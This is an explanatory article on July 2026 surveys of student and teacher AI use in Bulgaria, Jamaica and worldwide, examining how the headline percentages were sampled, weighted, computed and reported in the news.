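# How many students use AI for study: the surveys reported in July 2026 and what they show

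## What was reported in July 2026, and how to read such a survey

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that produces text, code or images on request. Students use it to explain lessons, summarise readings and check drafts, and sometimes to do their homework for them. Education ministries, universities and research groups survey students to find out how many use it. News outlets reported three of these surveys in the first ten days of July 2026, each with a headline figure close to or above 90%.

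The Bulgarian survey covers school pupils. BASSCOM, the country's association of software companies, carried it out for the Ministry of Education and Science. According to Bulgarian National Radio's *95% of Bulgarian students use AI for learning purposes* (1 July 2026), nearly 95% of pupils use AI for educational purposes, and almost half of all pupils do so daily or several times a week. The answers came from 10,038 pupils, 1,767 teachers and 210 head teachers at 63 schools.

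On 10 July, The College Fix gave American readers two worldwide figures in *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (faculty are university and college teachers). Both come from the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026), which 27,284 students and 18,114 faculty in 35 countries answered. The council is an alliance of universities and industry representatives. In the United States and Canada together, the survey found that 65% of students and 54% of faculty use AI. The College Fix mentioned the 35 countries but left out those two percentages. The University of Kansas, which took part in the survey, reported both the 65% and the worldwide student figure of 88% in KU Center for Teaching Excellence's *Worldwide, faculty express optimism about AI; in the U.S., not so much*.

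In Jamaica, Paul Golding and Tiou Clarke of the University of Technology studied students in secondary and tertiary education (colleges and universities). The Gleaner's *Copy, paste, repeat?* (5 July 2026) reported that 96% of the secondary students and 100% of the tertiary students used generative AI for academic tasks. Of the faculty who responded, 86.7% used AI for class preparation and other professional tasks. The article did not give the sample size for any of these percentages. Two days later, The Gleaner's editorial *AI policy for schools* (2026) extended the finding from the students studied to "practically all of Jamaica's tertiary and secondary students".

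By then figures of this size were common. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 95% of the 1,054 UK undergraduates surveyed used AI in at least one way, three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. College Board's *New Research* (2025) found that the share of American high school students using generative AI for schoolwork rose from 79% to 84% in the first half of 2025.

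### Four things a survey may count

Surveys can count students who "use AI" in several ways. *Any use* is the share of respondents who have used AI for study at all. *Frequent use* is the share who use it daily or several times a week. Researchers may also count use that breaks a rule, or use for a given task, such as summarising a reading or writing an essay.

Survey figures can differ widely depending on which kind of AI use they count. For example, in an invented group of 100 pupils, 5 have never used AI for study, 45 use it now and then, and 50 use it daily or several times a week. Twenty have handed in text that AI wrote, including 8 who did so after the teacher had forbidden it.

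| Question put to the 100 invented pupils | What it counts | Answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Have you ever used AI for study? | Any use | 95% |
| Do you use it daily or several times a week? | Frequent use | 50% |
| Have you handed in text that AI wrote? | Use for a given task | 20% |
| Have you done so where the teacher had forbidden it? | Use that breaks a rule | 8% |

The headlines of July 2026 all belong in the first row. The Digital Education Council asked students a yes-or-no question, "Have you used / are you using AI in your learning?" A student could answer yes after trying ChatGPT once and giving it up, or while using it every morning.

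The Bulgarian survey gave pupils four answers to choose from, so its results separate occasional from frequent use. Its final report, *Изследване на организационната, технологичната и педагогическата готовност за интеграция на изкуствен интелект* by Африканов and Ленкова (Afrikanov and Lenkova, 2026), gives 5.3% for "never", 47.0% for "sometimes", 29.2% for "several times a week" and 18.4% for "every day". In total, 94.7% used AI and 47.6% used it at least several times a week, but the largest group used it only sometimes. The council's earlier survey, of 3,839 students in 16 countries, showed a similar gap between any use and frequent use. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2024) reported 86% for any use, 54% for use at least weekly and 24% for daily use.

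Survey figures depend on what students use AI for as well as how often they use it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *AI* reported that in an Italian survey of secondary pupils, 94% used AI at least occasionally for any reason, while 84% used it for their studies. The newspaper put the 94% in its headline, but the 84% is the relevant figure for schoolwork.

The percentage can vary much more when surveys ask about particular tasks. Of the UK undergraduates, 94% used generative AI to help with assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly into it. Stephenson and Armstrong point out that some universities now encourage or require AI in assessments, so even the students in that 12% were not necessarily cheating.

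Forbidden use is the hardest of the four to measure. The Times Higher Education headline *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* describes what students said about their own use. Some of those who denied it will have obeyed the rule and others will have broken it without admitting it, and their answers alone cannot show which.

It also helps to check which students each percentage describes. The College Fix wrote that more than 60% of students find that AI leaves them more time for thinking through ideas, but the Digital Education Council had put that question only to students who use AI, and received 8,422 answers. The difference is small if nearly all students use AI, but if 65% do, 60% of users is only 39% of all students.

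### Who answered

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected, greater than zero. For example, a ministry could draw 2,000 names at random from a national register of pupils. Researchers can then generalise from the sample to the population and calculate the sampling error.

A *convenience sample* is made up of whoever the researchers could reach, or whoever chose to answer. The *Penn CBC GenAI Student Survey* is a clear example, and describes its sample as one. It recruited 119 University of Pennsylvania students in February 2026 at a campus event for people who build AI software, and 67% of them had already taken courses in AI or machine learning. Their answers are therefore not a sound basis for inferring what a typical Penn student does.

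The Bulgarian sample is far larger, but it also depends on volunteers. Африканов and Ленкова state that it is not statistically representative of the country's schools, and that more engaged schools and people may have taken part more often. More volunteers would not correct this, because if schools that are keen on AI sign up first, doubling their number still leaves out the others.

A partial remedy is *weighting*, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the make-up of the population. Dartmouth (2026), a survey by Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, used a weighted national sample of 1,003 American college students. To see the effect of weighting, take the survey that Times Higher Education covered, in which 59% of men and 44% of women called themselves regular users. Suppose a sample of such students were 70% women, but the population were half women.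 The unweighted rate of regular use would be 48.5%. Counting each woman's answer 0.71 times and each man's 1.67 times would give the two sexes equal weight and raise the rate to 51.5%.

Weighting works only for traits whose distribution in the population is known, such as sex, age or type of institution. No register records how much students like AI, though this probably affects who fills in a questionnaire about AI more than any other trait does.

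A *pooled figure* is one percentage computed over all respondents together, so larger groups affect it more. The Digital Education Council's 88% is an example. Its regional figures for students were 92% in Latin America, 85% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 78% in Asia-Pacific and 65% in the United States and Canada. The pooled figure is higher than three of the four, and a plain average of the regions would be 80%, so Latin American students must make up a large part of the total. That fits with the origin of the data, since the global survey draws on earlier regional ones and the Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education LATAM Survey 2026* (2026) had collected over 30,000 responses from students and staff at 29 institutions.

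Researchers can also draw a *cluster sample* by selecting whole schools or universities. Pupils at one school share teachers, rules and friends, so they resemble one another more than pupils picked at random would. The Bulgarian pupils came from 62 schools. If everyone within a school gave the same answer, their 10,038 questionnaires would hold only 62 separate pieces of information. Real pupils differ from their classmates, so the loss is much smaller, but a cluster sample still carries less information than its size suggests when members of each cluster resemble one another.

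### Whether the answers are true

All the figures so far are self-reported, meaning they record what respondents say they do, not what somebody observed or a computer logged. Students have reasons not to answer accurately. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas at the University of Chicago asked students about their own AI use and their peers' use. About 60% reported using AI themselves, while the figure for their peers was about 90%, according to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* The two numbers should be close, because the respondents and their peers belong to the same population.

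The researchers suspected *social desirability bias*, the tendency to describe one's own behaviour in ways others would approve of, even in an anonymous survey. They showed the result to a second group of undergraduates, who explained it mostly by shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work. This supports the idea that students under-report their own use, but it doesn't settle how much of the gap under-reporting explains. As KQED noted, students may be hiding their own use, overestimating everyone else's, or both. The Dartmouth survey found a similar gap on the narrower question of misuse, with students reporting much more of it among their peers than in themselves (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, 2026).

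Self-reports may well undercount the students who use AI at all, at least where students feel that AI is frowned upon. The effect is less clear in a school that promotes AI, where yes may be the approved answer.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect lottery of names would produce a slightly different percentage each time. The *margin of error* measures this luck of the draw. For a simple random sample, in which every member of the population has the same chance of selection, the usual formula is

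$$\text{margin} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share who gave the answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of respondents. The factor 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence: if researchers repeated the survey 100 times, they would expect the result to fall within the margin of the true value in about 95 of them.

Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the example of a survey with 1,067 respondents, in which a share of 50% has a margin of 3 percentage points. The margin is widest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so a share of 95% in the same sample has a margin of 1.3 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. Subgroups have wider margins than the whole sample. In a survey of 1,000 people, a subgroup of 200 has a margin of about 7 points,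 so a difference of 5 points between two such subgroups could easily be chance.

The formula doesn't work when *p* = 1, as for the Jamaican tertiary students, because it gives a margin of zero however many people answered. Statisticians instead use the rule of thumb that if all *n* members of a random sample say yes, the true share is probably above 1 − 3/*n*. That is 90% for 30 respondents and 99% for 300, so readers need to know the sample size to interpret a result of 100%.

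The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, stresses in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin of error is meaningful only for probability samples. Weighting and clustering usually widen it, which statisticians call the design effect. The formula gives a margin for any sample, however it was drawn. For the Digital Education Council's 27,284 students it would be 0.4 of a percentage point, but that doesn't help a reader in the United States or Canada, where the share was 23 points below the headline figure.

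The formula also leaves out people who did not answer. In another invented example, researchers pick 1,000 pupils at random and 600 reply, of whom 95% use AI. If only 70% of the 400 who did not reply use AI, the true share among the 1,000 is 85%. The survey result is then off by 10 points, although the calculated margin of error is under 2 points. The formula does not account for the wording of the question or the honesty of the answers either.

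Election polls give some idea of the size of these other errors, because they can be checked against the actual vote. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris compared 10,443 American polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin of error, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone, and the realistic margin was roughly double the stated one. Researchers who survey students about AI seldom have a comparable result to check against.

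## Bulgaria: pupils, teachers and head teachers in 63 schools

BASSCOM and the education ministry wanted to know whether Bulgarian schools were ready for AI. The share of pupils who already use it was one of many results. The two authors worked on the study from October 2025 to March 2026 and collected the questionnaires between December and February. They also held 12 focus groups, six with pupils and six with teachers and school managers together. BASSCOM presented the results in Sofia on 30 June 2026.

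Африканов and Ленкова define readiness as a school's ability to use AI in a lasting, safe and educationally useful way. Besides computers, a school needs rules, staff responsible for those rules, teachers who can build AI into lessons, and pupils who know when not to use it. Most of the questionnaire therefore consisted of statements that respondents rated from 1 to 5, with 5 for the strongest agreement.

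### Who took part

The schools volunteered. The researchers wanted schools from as much of the country as possible, and pupils from 25 of Bulgaria's 28 provinces replied. The researchers do not report how many schools they invited, how many declined, or what share of each school's pupils answered. The national news agency, BTA, called the study a nationwide survey in *Bulgarian Software Association Report Looks at Schools’ Readiness for AI* (2026), and so did BNR. That description fits the geographic spread, but schools that volunteer may not be representative of all Bulgarian schools.

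Some provinces are overrepresented in the sample. Targovishte and Gabrovo, two small provinces, supplied 11% of the pupils, slightly more than Burgas and Sofia province combined, where far more people live. Африканов and Ленкова mention no weighting to correct for this. Another 42% of the pupils came from the city of Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, which contain the country's three largest cities.

Three quarters of the pupils were 14 or older and only 4.3% were under 12, so the headline figure mainly describes teenagers. The paper does not give the share of AI users at each age, which makes the figure a poor guide to AI use in primary schools.

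Of the 210 people whom news reports called head teachers, 40 ran a school and 106 were deputy heads. The rest included 15 accountants or finance officers, 14 IT managers and 10 secretaries. Африканов and Ленкова call the group "leaders" and administrative staff. Their jobs matter when they rate their own school's rules and equipment, because an accountant may know little about what happens in class.

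### What the pupils answered

The headline figure of 94.7% excludes the 5.3% of pupils who answered "never" when asked how often they use AI for learning. In a separate question about tools, 5.2% said they use no AI tools, so the pupils seem to have answered consistently. The most common answer on frequency, "sometimes", was also the vaguest, since it could mean once a week or once a term.

Pupils are much more likely to use AI than the population as a whole. Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute found in its 2025 household survey that 22.5% of people used generative AI. The two surveys asked different questions at different times, but that could hardly explain a 70-point gap.

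Pupils could name several tools. ChatGPT was the most common, named by 88.5% of pupils, followed by Google's Gemini (61.1%) and Canva, a design program with AI functions (33.1%). Fewer pupils named BgGPT, a free Bulgarian-language model developed by the research institute INSAIT (10.6%), or Microsoft Copilot (9.4%). In 2024 the ministry and Google began a pilot project that brought Gemini into more than 200 schools, which may explain part of Gemini's share.

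Few pupils credited their school with teaching them to use these tools. The answers were:

| Where pupils learned to use AI | Share |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 56.0% |
| From friends | 18.3% |
| From TikTok or YouTube | 16.6% |
| From school or teachers | 6.5% |
| From parents | 2.6% |

The newspaper Sega used the school figure in its headline, *Само 6,5% от учениците са се научили как да ползват ИИ в училище* (2026; "Only 6.5% of pupils learned how to use AI at school"). The article reported that 56% had taught themselves "entirely", but Африканов and Ленкова write only that these pupils learned by themselves. The five shares add up to 100%, which suggests each pupil could pick only one source. A pupil who worked out ChatGPT at home and later had two lessons on it would probably be counted as self-taught.

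So the 6.5% is better read as the share of pupils for whom school was the main source. More pupils than that have had some teaching about AI, since 26.9% agreed in the same questionnaire that they study AI specifically in at least one subject. That is still far below the 94.7% who use it.

The pupils also rated statements about what they use AI for. Getting ideas had the highest average rating (3.73), followed by improving texts (3.43) and understanding lessons more easily (3.25). Fewer pupils agreed with statements about avoiding work: 37.4% said they use AI to finish a task faster or with less effort, 26.4% use it to do tasks in their place, and 21.8% prefer that it solve the task for them. The true shares may be higher, because pupils were reporting on a sensitive subject in a questionnaire that reached them through their schools.

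Африканов and Ленкова average those last three statements into an index of "substitutive use", in which AI replaces the pupil's own effort. The index averages 2.70 for all pupils, 3.56 for those who use AI every day and 1.60 for those who say they never use it. Daily users score lowest on "self-regulation", 3.10 against an average of 3.66, and the two researchers conclude that frequent use goes with weaker self-control.

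The second result adds less than it seems to, because the two indices overlap. One of the three statements in the self-regulation index is "I can judge when AI helps me and when I should rely on myself", but the other two come from the substitution index, with the scoring reversed. A pupil who scores high on one index will therefore tend to score low on the other. The remaining finding is that daily users more often let AI do the work. That could be because heavy use creates the habit, or because pupils who want to avoid work use AI more. The authors state that a survey taken at one moment cannot establish cause.

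In the focus groups, pupils described using AI in tests, including by photographing the questions and receiving answers during the test. Teachers in the other groups said they were looking for defences, such as asking pupils to explain their work aloud.

More than half of the pupils (53.5%) were not sure whether their school had rules for using AI in learning, while 24.7% said it did and 21.8% said it did not. Among teachers, 54.8% agreed that there was an official policy, so some schools may have policies that their pupils don't know about. A smaller share of managers, 38.6%, agreed that their school had internal rules on AI.

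### The two teacher scores

The ministry, as reported by Sega, contrasted teachers' high theoretical preparation (4.20) with their actual use of AI in teaching (3.62). Both numbers are average levels of agreement on the scale from 1 to 5, not results from tests or lesson observations, and they cannot be converted into percentages of teachers.

The 4.20 averages four statements: that the teacher knows what AI is, is familiar with various AI tools, understands how they work and where their limits lie, and knows how to use them at work. The 3.62 averages nine statements about teaching practice. Африканов and Ленкова publish the average for six of them:

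| Statement | Average | Teachers who agree (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|
| I know the risks of using AI | 4.47 | 85.6% |
| I know which tasks are unsuitable for AI | 4.23 | 77.1% |
| I show pupils how to check AI content critically | 3.35 | 49.1% |
| I set creative tasks in which pupils can use AI | 3.31 | 48.1% |
| I am confident managing pupils' use of AI in class | 3.30 | 45.6% |
| I track how AI affects learning and adapt | 3.29 | 46.3% |

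The other three statements are about confidence in teaching with AI, comfort in trying new tools, and experimenting with new ways of using them. While 58.2% said they were comfortable experimenting, only 48.4% said they did it.

The first two statements in the table are about knowledge, but they count towards the practice score and raise it. Without them, the remaining seven average about 3.41, if few teachers skipped questions, and the gap between knowledge and practice grows from 0.58 to about 0.8 of a point. Part of the gap comes from the choice of statements, because teachers can more easily agree that they know what AI is than that they track its effect on learning.

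Teachers' scores also varied widely. On the practice score, 42.3% of teachers scored 4 or more, while 23.4% scored below 3. Teachers with up to five years' experience averaged 3.83, compared with 3.39 for those with more than 20 years. The more experienced group made up 43.2% of the sample, so its answers strongly affect the 3.62 average. Upper secondary teachers averaged 3.71 and primary teachers 3.43.

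Teachers described in their own words what they most often use AI for, and the researchers sorted the replies by theme. Of the usable replies, 39.1% mentioned generating tasks and exercises, 32.5% planning lessons and materials, 12.2% adapting work to different pupils, 11.0% professional development, and 6.9% assessment and feedback. The researchers also asked how teachers had used AI in teaching or assessment. Of the usable replies to this question, 26.4% mentioned preparing materials, 15.3% activities with pupils in class, and 5.5% designing assignments that pupils could not simply hand over to AI.

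So teachers use AI mainly before the lesson, while pupils use it for the work that follows. These percentages are shares of the replies, not of all 1,767 teachers. Африканов and Ленкова do not report what share of teachers use AI at all, so the pupils' 94.7% cannot be compared with a figure for teachers.

### Differences between schools

The clearest difference in the study is between how adults and pupils at the same school rate its equipment. For the statement that the school's internet works without trouble, teachers averaged 4.27, while managers averaged 4.49 and pupils 2.86 on similar statements. On whether there are enough devices, teachers averaged 4.26 and pupils 3.02, although the pupils' statement was specifically about devices on which they could use AI when they needed it.

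In all 57 schools where the researchers could compare teachers with pupils, teachers gave technology a higher score than pupils did. The gap averaged 1.14 points and ranged from 0.28 to 1.87. Pupils in the focus groups explained that a school may own equipment they cannot access. Some described computer rooms with very old machines, while others described a school device for every pupil.

Schools also differed in how managers rated their ethical safeguards, such as written rules, data protection and a way to report misuse. The researchers averaged the managers' ratings at each of 54 schools. Twelve schools scored 4 or more, 23 scored between 3 and 4, and 19 scored below 3. These counts are rough because there were fewer than four managers per school on average, so one person's opinion could move a school from one band to another.

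Africanov and Lenkova's report contains no similar breakdown for AI use itself, so it is unclear whether nearly all schools were close to 95%, or whether some were at 99% and others at 80%. The amount of variation between schools also affects how much information the 10,038 answers provide.

### How much the 10,038 answers are worth

The *design effect* measures how much precision a cluster sample loses. If every school supplies the same number of pupils, it is

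$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of pupils per school and *ρ* (rho) is the within-school correlation. This correlation is 0 when two pupils at the same school are no more alike than any other two, and 1 when everyone at a school gives the same answer. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

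The 62 schools in the pupil survey supplied an average of 162 pupils each. If the correlation between answers from pupils at the same school is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 161 × 0.05, or about 9. The 10,038 answers are then about as informative as 1,100 from a simple random sample, and the margin of error for the 94.7% figure widens from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. For the share of frequent users, it would mean that schools typically lie about 11 points above or below the average, which is plausible but could be too low or too high. Other values give these results:

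| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Equivalent random sample | Margin for any use (94.7%) | Margin for frequent use (47.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,038 | 0.4 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 3,850 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.05 | 9.0 | 1,110 | 1.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 0.10 | 17.1 | 590 | 1.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 0.20 | 33.2 | 300 | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |

The calculation also assumes equal numbers of pupils per school, but schools differ in size, which makes the design effect larger. For example, if the number of pupils per school had a standard deviation of 60% of the average, the design effect at a correlation of 0.05 would be about 12 and the margin of error for any use would be 1.5 points.

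The headline finding still holds, because even in the last row of the table more than 92% of pupils use AI. The claim that "almost half" use it frequently is a little less certain, since the same row gives a range of 42% to 53%.

But the calculation assumes that BASSCOM picked the schools at random, when in fact they volunteered. They are a small fraction of all schools in Bulgaria, so the national figure depends almost entirely on the other schools. If 80% of pupils in those schools used AI, the national share would be close to 80%.

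Some outside evidence also suggests that the true figure is high. BNR's *AI helps personalise learning in Bulgarian schools* (2025) covered an April 2025 survey, which it described as nationally representative. Teachers in that survey reported that more than 85% of pupils do homework and study with digital assistants. This is weak support, because teachers can only estimate what pupils do at home, and an educational institution for the creative industries ran the survey. Still, it also found high use, at least eight months before BASSCOM's fieldwork. The great majority of Bulgarian teenagers probably use AI for schoolwork, but the exact figure of 95% applies only to the schools that took part.

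### BASSCOM's interest in the result

Alexander Angelov, a board member of the software industry association BASSCOM, proposed the study to the education minister, according to BTA's *Two day conference became platform for exchange of educational innovations*. He said it was important because European funding was available for technology, especially AI. BASSCOM has more than 150 member companies with a combined annual revenue of over 10 billion leva (about €5 billion). Angelov and ten other experts from the BASSCOM community later sat on the study's working group.

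The ministry commissioned the study partly to support the design of investment programmes, BTA reported. An association of software companies was therefore measuring demand in a market where its members could win contracts. The study found that pupils already use AI on a large scale and that schools are not ready for it, which are the two findings that would help the association most.

Some of the recommendations fit that interest. Африканов and Ленкова call for AI tools that the ministry would license centrally or recommend, reliable internet and devices in classrooms, and practical training for teachers. Software companies could sell much of this. But the school managers wanted similar things. When the researchers asked them what support they needed from the ministry, 44.5% of usable replies mentioned training and 28.9% mentioned central licences or approved tools. The industry would earn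 little from other recommendations, such as a written policy of two or three pages at every school, oral defences of homework, and a say for pupils in the rules.

The paper also reports results that do not help a sales pitch. For instance, managers rated their schools' supply of devices at 4.44 out of 5, which gives them little reason to buy more. The paper states the study's limits, including the volunteer sample, the reliance on self-reports and the possibility that respondents gave the answers they thought desirable.

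The sponsor's interest matters less for some figures than for others. The 94.7% comes from counting answers to one question, which leaves little room for interpretation. The composite scores depended on which statements the researchers grouped together, and the themes in the open replies depended on how they sorted those replies. Африканов and Ленкова used AI tools to help process the data and produce the tables and charts, but they write that the team formulated and approved the main conclusions. There are a few small discrepancies. For example, the teachers' score for organisational readiness is 3.85 in the main text and 3.87 in an appendix.

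They suggest repeating the survey from time to time. The ministry had already proposed an AI literacy framework and curriculum changes before the results came out. A second round would be more useful to it if an independent body chose the schools at random, as the organisers of PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, already do.

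## Universities worldwide: the survey behind "nearly 90%"

The Digital Education Council works mainly for universities. It writes reports for its members, holds monthly online briefings, and runs working groups and training courses. The council presented its global survey at one of these briefings on 23 June 2026, 17 days before The College Fix wrote about it. Its two leaders concluded that universities had responded to AI too slowly, and offered members support in catching up. So the council, like BASSCOM in Bulgaria, found a need that its own services could meet. This doesn't cast doubt on the percentages, but it is a reason to compare the council's wording with the students' answers.

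The council seems to have reused answers from its earlier Latin American survey, which make up a large part of the global data. Its partner in that survey was Tecnológico de Monterrey, a Mexican university and founding member of the council, and two education networks helped distribute the questionnaire. The Digital Education Council's *92% of Students and 79% of Faculty Actively Engaging with AI* (2026) announced the results in February. The Latin American figures in the global report match those in the announcement, both for AI use and for smaller questions. In both, for example, 94% of faculty expect to use AI in future teaching.

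The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) took part and later published its own analysis. *Estudio DEC sobre la Inteligencia Artificial en la Educación Superior* (Benavides Lara, Escalante Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Latin American survey included 22,941 students and 7,319 faculty from ten countries. Fifteen of the 29 institutions were Mexican. Thetudy also states that the sample was not a probability sample.

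Some of the respondents counted as university students were school pupils. UNAM teaches upper secondary pupils as well as undergraduates, and these pupils made up 53.3% of its 5,509 student respondents. That is about 2,900 pupils, or roughly one in eight of all the Latin American students. The questionnaire had no option for their level of study, so they appear in the data under "other". Almost a third of UNAM's respondents were under 16.

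### Use by region

| Region | Students who use AI in their learning | Faculty who use AI in their teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 92% | 79% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 85% | 78% |
| Asia-Pacific | 78% | 82% |
| United States and Canada | 65% | 54% |
| All respondents pooled | 88% | 77% |
| Plain average of the four regions | 80% | 73% |

The United States and Canada rank last in both columns, by a wide margin among faculty. The Digital Education Council describes faculty as trailing students, which is true in three regions, but in Asia-Pacific faculty are four points ahead.

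All these figures count any use of AI, but for Latin America the Digital Education Council also published results on how much people use it. The council's *AI Adoption Is Nearly Universal Among Students, But Confidence Is Not* (2026) reported that 67% of students there use AI daily or weekly. TecScience's *Latin America Leads the Way in the Use of AI*, an article from Tecnológico de Monterrey, said that 92% use it "regularly", which misstates any use as frequent use. The gap between any use and heavy use is larger among faculty. The council's *High Adoption, Conservative Usage* reported that 88% of Latin American faculty described their use as "minimal" to "moderate".

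Results also varied within a region. At UNAM, two thirds of the faculty who answered had used AI in their teaching, well below the Latin American figure of 79%. Yet in UNAM's own study a year earlier, more than 80% of its teachers reported using AI. Benavides Lara and colleagues treat the two results as consistent but note that the studies worded their questions differently. Different teachers may also have answered.

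### How a worldwide figure came to look American

The College Fix, an American news site about higher education, didn't name a country in its headline. The only regional result in its article was that 73% of students in the United States and Canada worried about others gaining an unfair advantage from AI. The article then compared the findings with a survey of 1,057 faculty at American institutions, and ended with American job postings and new degrees at Syracuse University.

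Nothing in the article was false, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that nearly 90% of American students and 77% of American faculty use AI. The two worldwide figures were probably mistaken for American ones when readers with that impression repeated the headline to an American audience.

American writers had already used the council's worldwide figures in this way. In October 2025, Legal Insurrection's *A Shocking Percentage of College Students Are Using AI Academically* described a survey of American students and added that it was "not an outlier", because the council had found that 86% of students across 16 countries used AI. The site correctly labelled the figure as global, but use in other countries is weak evidence of whether an American result is typical, as the regional figures published the following June showed.

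The correct figures, 65% of students and 54% of faculty, are for the United States and Canada together, and the council gives none for the United States alone. It also hasn't released results for individual universities, so the only North American participants known publicly are those that have said they took part, such as the University of Kansas.

The 65% may well be too low for American students in general. *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (Price, 2026) reported a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which just 13% of nearly 4,000 American students said they never use AI for schoolwork. Higher Ed Dive reported a poll by the education software company Instructure, which found that 90% of college students use AI in class at least occasionally. So the claim that "nearly 90% of American students use AI" could be roughly right, but it is wrong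 to cite the council's survey for it, because that survey found 65%.

### What the 88% is made of

The pooled student figure is eight points above the plain average of the regions. The council's report gives neither the number of students in each region nor any weighting. If the council simply pooled the answers, the gap reveals something about who answered. Let *w* be the share of students who were Latin American, and *x* the percentage of AI users among all the other students. Then

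$$92w + x(1-w) = 88 \quad\text{so}\quad w = \frac{88-x}{92-x}$$

The other students came from regions with rates of 85%, 78% and 65%, so *x* must lie between 65 and 85. If *x* is 85, *w* is 3/7, or 43%. If *x* is 65, *w* is 23/27, or 85%. Latin Americans therefore made up between about 43% and 85% of the students. The council rounds its percentages to whole numbers, so the range could be as wide as 29% to 89%.

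The Latin American survey had 22,941 students, 84% of the 27,284 in the global survey. This is just within the range, but it leaves only 4,343 students for the rest of the world. About 67% of those would have to use AI for the pooled figure to reach 88%, so most of them would have to be American or Canadian.

This also can't be right because, in the report, 8,422 respondents answered the questions meant only for AI users, almost twice the 4,343 students who supposedly came from outside Latin America. Those 8,422 can't include all the Latin American users either, because there would be about 21,100 of them (92% of 22,941).

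One possible explanation is that the council mixed up two counts when it added up its totals. Subtracting the Latin American respondents from the published totals leaves 4,343 students and 10,795 faculty in the other regions. Suppose it was really the other way round, with 10,795 students and 4,343 faculty. The numbers of answers printed under the charts then agree with the percentages in the charts:

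| Answers outside Latin America | Share of respondents, totals as published | Share if the two counts are swapped | Percentage in the council's charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,422 students who use AI | Impossible (more than 100%) | 78% | 65% to 85%, by region |
| 6,190 students with AI in at least a few courses | Impossible (more than 100%) | 57% | 57% |
| 3,174 faculty who use AI | 29% | 73% | 54% to 82%, by region |
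| 3,862 faculty whose institution has some approach to AI | 36% | 89% | 89% |

The council says 11,181 faculty answered its questions on AI policies, which is exactly 3,862 plus the 7,319 Latin American faculty. This further match is hard to attribute to chance. The swapped counts also put AI use at 87.5% of students (about 29,500 of 33,736) and 76.8% of faculty (8,956 of 11,662), which round to the published 88% and 77%.

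If this is what happened, 68% of the students were Latin American, and the survey had more students and fewer faculty than the council and the news reports said. The total of 45,398 responses would stay the same. But this is an inference from arithmetic, and only the council's regional counts could confirm it. The council might, for example, have included only some of the Latin American students in its total.

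The 88% depends heavily on Latin America, and so on the universities that recruited the most respondents there. UNAM alone supplied about a quarter of the Latin American students. A true worldwide figure would weight each region by the number of students enrolled in it. The 88% doesn't do this, and neither does the plain average of 80%, which treats the four regions as equal in size, but the gap between the two shows how much the result depends on the weighting.

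### What students use AI for, and what they notice

The council asked the 8,422 AI users what they usually use AI for and let them choose several answers. The most common was searching for information (58%), followed by brainstorming (54%), refining written work (49%), learning new concepts (45%), drafting work (43%) and summarising documents (43%). Searching for information was also the main use in Latin America, according to TecScience, which pointed out that most language models are not search engines.

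The council also asked these students what changes they had noticed in how they learn or work as they used AI more:

| Change noticed | Share of AI users |
|---|---|
| Less time on repetitive tasks, more on thinking through ideas | 61% |
| Attempting more challenging work than before | 31% |
| Finding it harder to work through problems without AI | 21% |
| Depending on AI to produce better work | 20% |
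| Retaining less because of relying on AI | 19% |
| No real change | 15% |

The first answer combines two changes, saving time and thinking more. A student who saves an hour on formatting references and spends it on something else has noticed only the time saved, but might still have chosen this answer. The 61% is therefore weak evidence that most students think more because of AI. The answer about retaining less bears most clearly on learning, and nearly one in five users chose it.

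Since students could choose more than one answer, the share who noticed at least one of the three signs of dependence could be anywhere from 21%, if the same students ticked all three, to 60%, if no student ticked more than one. The Digital Education Council doesn't report this share, or how many students noticed both a benefit and a loss. The second figure would be useful because a student could well attempt harder work with AI and also become less able to manage without it.

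Although the council presents these results as global, they probably leave out Latin America, because there are far too few answers to include its students. The 88% would then mostly describe Latin American students, while the 61% would describe AI users in the other three regions. If 10,795 students from those regions took the survey, the 61% of users would be 48% of all students surveyed there.

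The council asked students who used AI about its overall influence on their studies. Of these, 43% called it somewhat helpful, 32% very helpful and 13% game-changing. Only 6% said it was mostly negative. Students were less impressed by the AI that their teachers had built into courses. Among those who had encountered it, 24% said it felt mostly new and novel, with limited benefit for learning. In the United States and Canada, 42% said so.

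Two thirds of students (66%) also agreed that AI could make learning too shallow and discourage critical thinking and creativity, as did 81% of those in the United States and Canada. Among faculty, 73% agreed that students use AI at the expense of developing their own skills. The council didn't test what anyone had learned, so these answers are opinions, and the students' reports of changes in themselves are impressions.

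### Where the wording goes further than the answers

The council's report gives conflicting figures for the share of students in the US and Canada who would support a ban on AI. One page is headed "More Than Half of US & Canada Students Would Support an AI Ban", but the summary at the front gives 43%. The KU Center for Teaching Excellence reported 55%, compared with 23% globally.

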